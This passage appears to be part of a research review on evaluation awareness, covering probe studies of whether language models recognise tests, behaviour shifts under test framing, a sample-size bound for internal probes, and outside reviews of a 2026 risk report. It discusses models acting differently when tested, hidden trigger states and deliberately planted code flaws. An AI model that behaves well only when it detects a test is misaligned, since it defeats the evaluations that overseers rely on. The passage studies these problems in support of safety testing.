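*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used this two-by-two design to check whether probes can detect that a model recognizes a test. A probe is a simple classifier, used here to predict from a model's internal activity whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. Earlier studies trained probes on benchmark questions and user chats, and took high accuracy as evidence that models represent being tested.

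The four groups of prompts were:

- **Benchmark format, test:** questions from MMLU, GSM8K and ARC.
- **Casual format, real use:** the first messages of user chats, chosen to match the benchmark questions in length.
- **Benchmark format, real use:** user messages that another model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.
- **Casual format, test:** the opening lines of conversations from a dialogue benchmark.

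Devbunova trained one probe on only the first two groups, as earlier studies had done, and another on all four. Both read the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B. These are the shares of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

| Training | Benchmark, test | Casual, test | Casual, real use | Benchmark, real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two groups | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

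The first probe had learned to recognise the layout. It flagged almost no user messages rewritten in a formal academic tone with their structure unchanged, so tone wasn't the cue.

Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the difference between tests and real use, but it may have learned to recognise the dialogue benchmark and DeepSeek's writing style, since its held-out prompts came from the same sources as its training prompts. The opening line of an everyday conversation contains little to mark it as a test, so a score of 100% looks more like recognition of the source. It is also debatable whether a user's question still counts as real use after somebody has turned it into a multiple-choice item. Neither probe classified any prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests, although recognition matters most for those tests.

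Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, later used Devbunova's prompts to test what models say. They first asked 37 open models whether each of 500 conversations came from a test or real use. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. On Devbunova's prompts, the best score was 0.622. Gemma-2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama-3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, so neither did better than guessing. Both called nearly everything in a benchmark layout a test. Layout may not explain the entire drop, because single prompts also give fewer clues than whole conversations.

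Nayan and colleagues also measured whether such cues change behaviour. They gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, with and without an added line about the situation. On average, models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the line said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If the models were behaving well only for tests, the claim that the situation was real should have made them comply more. But a model may not accept that claim, or the added line may make it more cautious. A tester who has only the outputs can't easily separate these explanations.

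The results here also depended on the scorer. With a model as judge, 21 of 140 comparisons between an original request and a reframed one showed a significant effect, but with a keyword program, only one did.

### Whether access to a model's internals solves this

Srivastava argues that internal access gets round the problem of rare triggers. Suppose a probe can tell when the model is in its trigger state, with sensitivity Se and specificity Sp as defined earlier for judges. Its quality is γ = Se + Sp − 1. To estimate the risk to within t, with a probability of at most η of a larger error, the theorem requires

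m = 18 × ln(12/η)/(γ²t²)

inputs from real use and the same number from the test. The formula doesn't contain ε, so the rarity of triggers in the test no longer seems to matter.

This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the theorem assumes the tester has samples of real use, which the black-box tester in the earlier bound didn't have. If Se and Sp are both 0.9, estimating the risk to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 62,000 inputs of each kind. The tester could get the same precision by running the model on about 740 samples of real use and scoring its replies. The proof also treats the average harm on flagged test inputs as if all m inputs contributed to it, when only the flagged ones do, so the tester needs even more inputs if few of the test inputs contain a trigger.

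A probe could still help when harm is hard to see in the output, such as a subtle flaw that a model deliberately puts into a program. But the theorem also assumes that the tester knows how accurate the probe is. On the kinds of prompts it was trained on, Devbunova's first probe had a γ of 0.988 + 1 − 1 = 0.988. On the other two groups, it recognised none of the tests and only 5.5% of the prompts from real use, so γ was 0 + 0.055 − 1 = −0.945, much worse than guessing. A tester who used the first figure to correct results from those two groups would be badly wrong.

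*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, published in August 2026, examines probes that involve no such training. To build one, a researcher subtracts a model's average internal activity on prompts that suggest ordinary use from its average on prompts that announce a test. The difference is a direction in the space of internal activity, and the probe's score is how well that direction separates other test prompts from other real ones. The paper uses 36 such directions for each model, one for each combination of six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, with the task text kept identical.

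The choice of prompts could determine whether larger models appeared better or worse at recognising tests. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between a model's size and its score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the prompt pair. It was positive for 21 of the 36 pairs and negative for 15, so a researcher who used only one pair could have reached either conclusion.

The directions also depended on the prompts. Directions from the same prompt pair but different items were almost identical, while those from different pairs were about 68° apart on average. Lasting differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. With one prompt pair, reliability, measured by the generalizability coefficient, was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it to 0.021, and unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.541.

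A program that only counted words could separate the test prompts from the real ones with an AUROC of 0.993. A probe could score just as well by detecting surface features, so a high score doesn't show that the model represents being tested. The reliability figures come from only four models with at most 7 billion parameters, and they varied a lot in the study's replications on two other model families, but the dependence on prompts appeared in all three.

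Testers with internal access still have to choose wording and format. A probe needs labelled examples, which someone has to write or collect, just as someone has to write the items for a black-box test.

With access to a model's internals, researchers can change its internal activity directly and see whether its behaviour changes, which they can't do with inputs and outputs alone. Devbunova cites work in which researchers trained a model to behave differently under test and found an internal direction whose removal suppressed that behaviour. Nayan and colleagues report that pushing models along such directions changed results on three tasks, while pushing them along random directions did not. These results are better evidence than a probe's accuracy because they show that the direction affects what the model does, but they don't prove that the direction represents recognising a test.

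### A safety conclusion that rested on limited capability

These limits apply in practice to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" in the previous report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Two of its main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

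In October, METR published an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident its methods would have detected a higher risk.

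The review was fairly light, as Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto or redact their text, although it made no redactions. Their reasoning still fits the theory. In Srivastava's bound, the possible error is proportional to L, the extra harm that a model does on trigger inputs. A model that can't cause a catastrophe has a small L for catastrophic harm, however it behaves in untested situations. A record of good behaviour doesn't give this protection, because it covers only situations like those in the tests.

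Evidence about alignment also has a weaker basis. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on companies' alignment benchmarks.

Limited capability is also hard to prove, since a model may fail a task only because the tester didn't find the right prompt or tools. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's report, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

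In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Future reviews may therefore be unable to rely on models' limited capability as much as the October review did.
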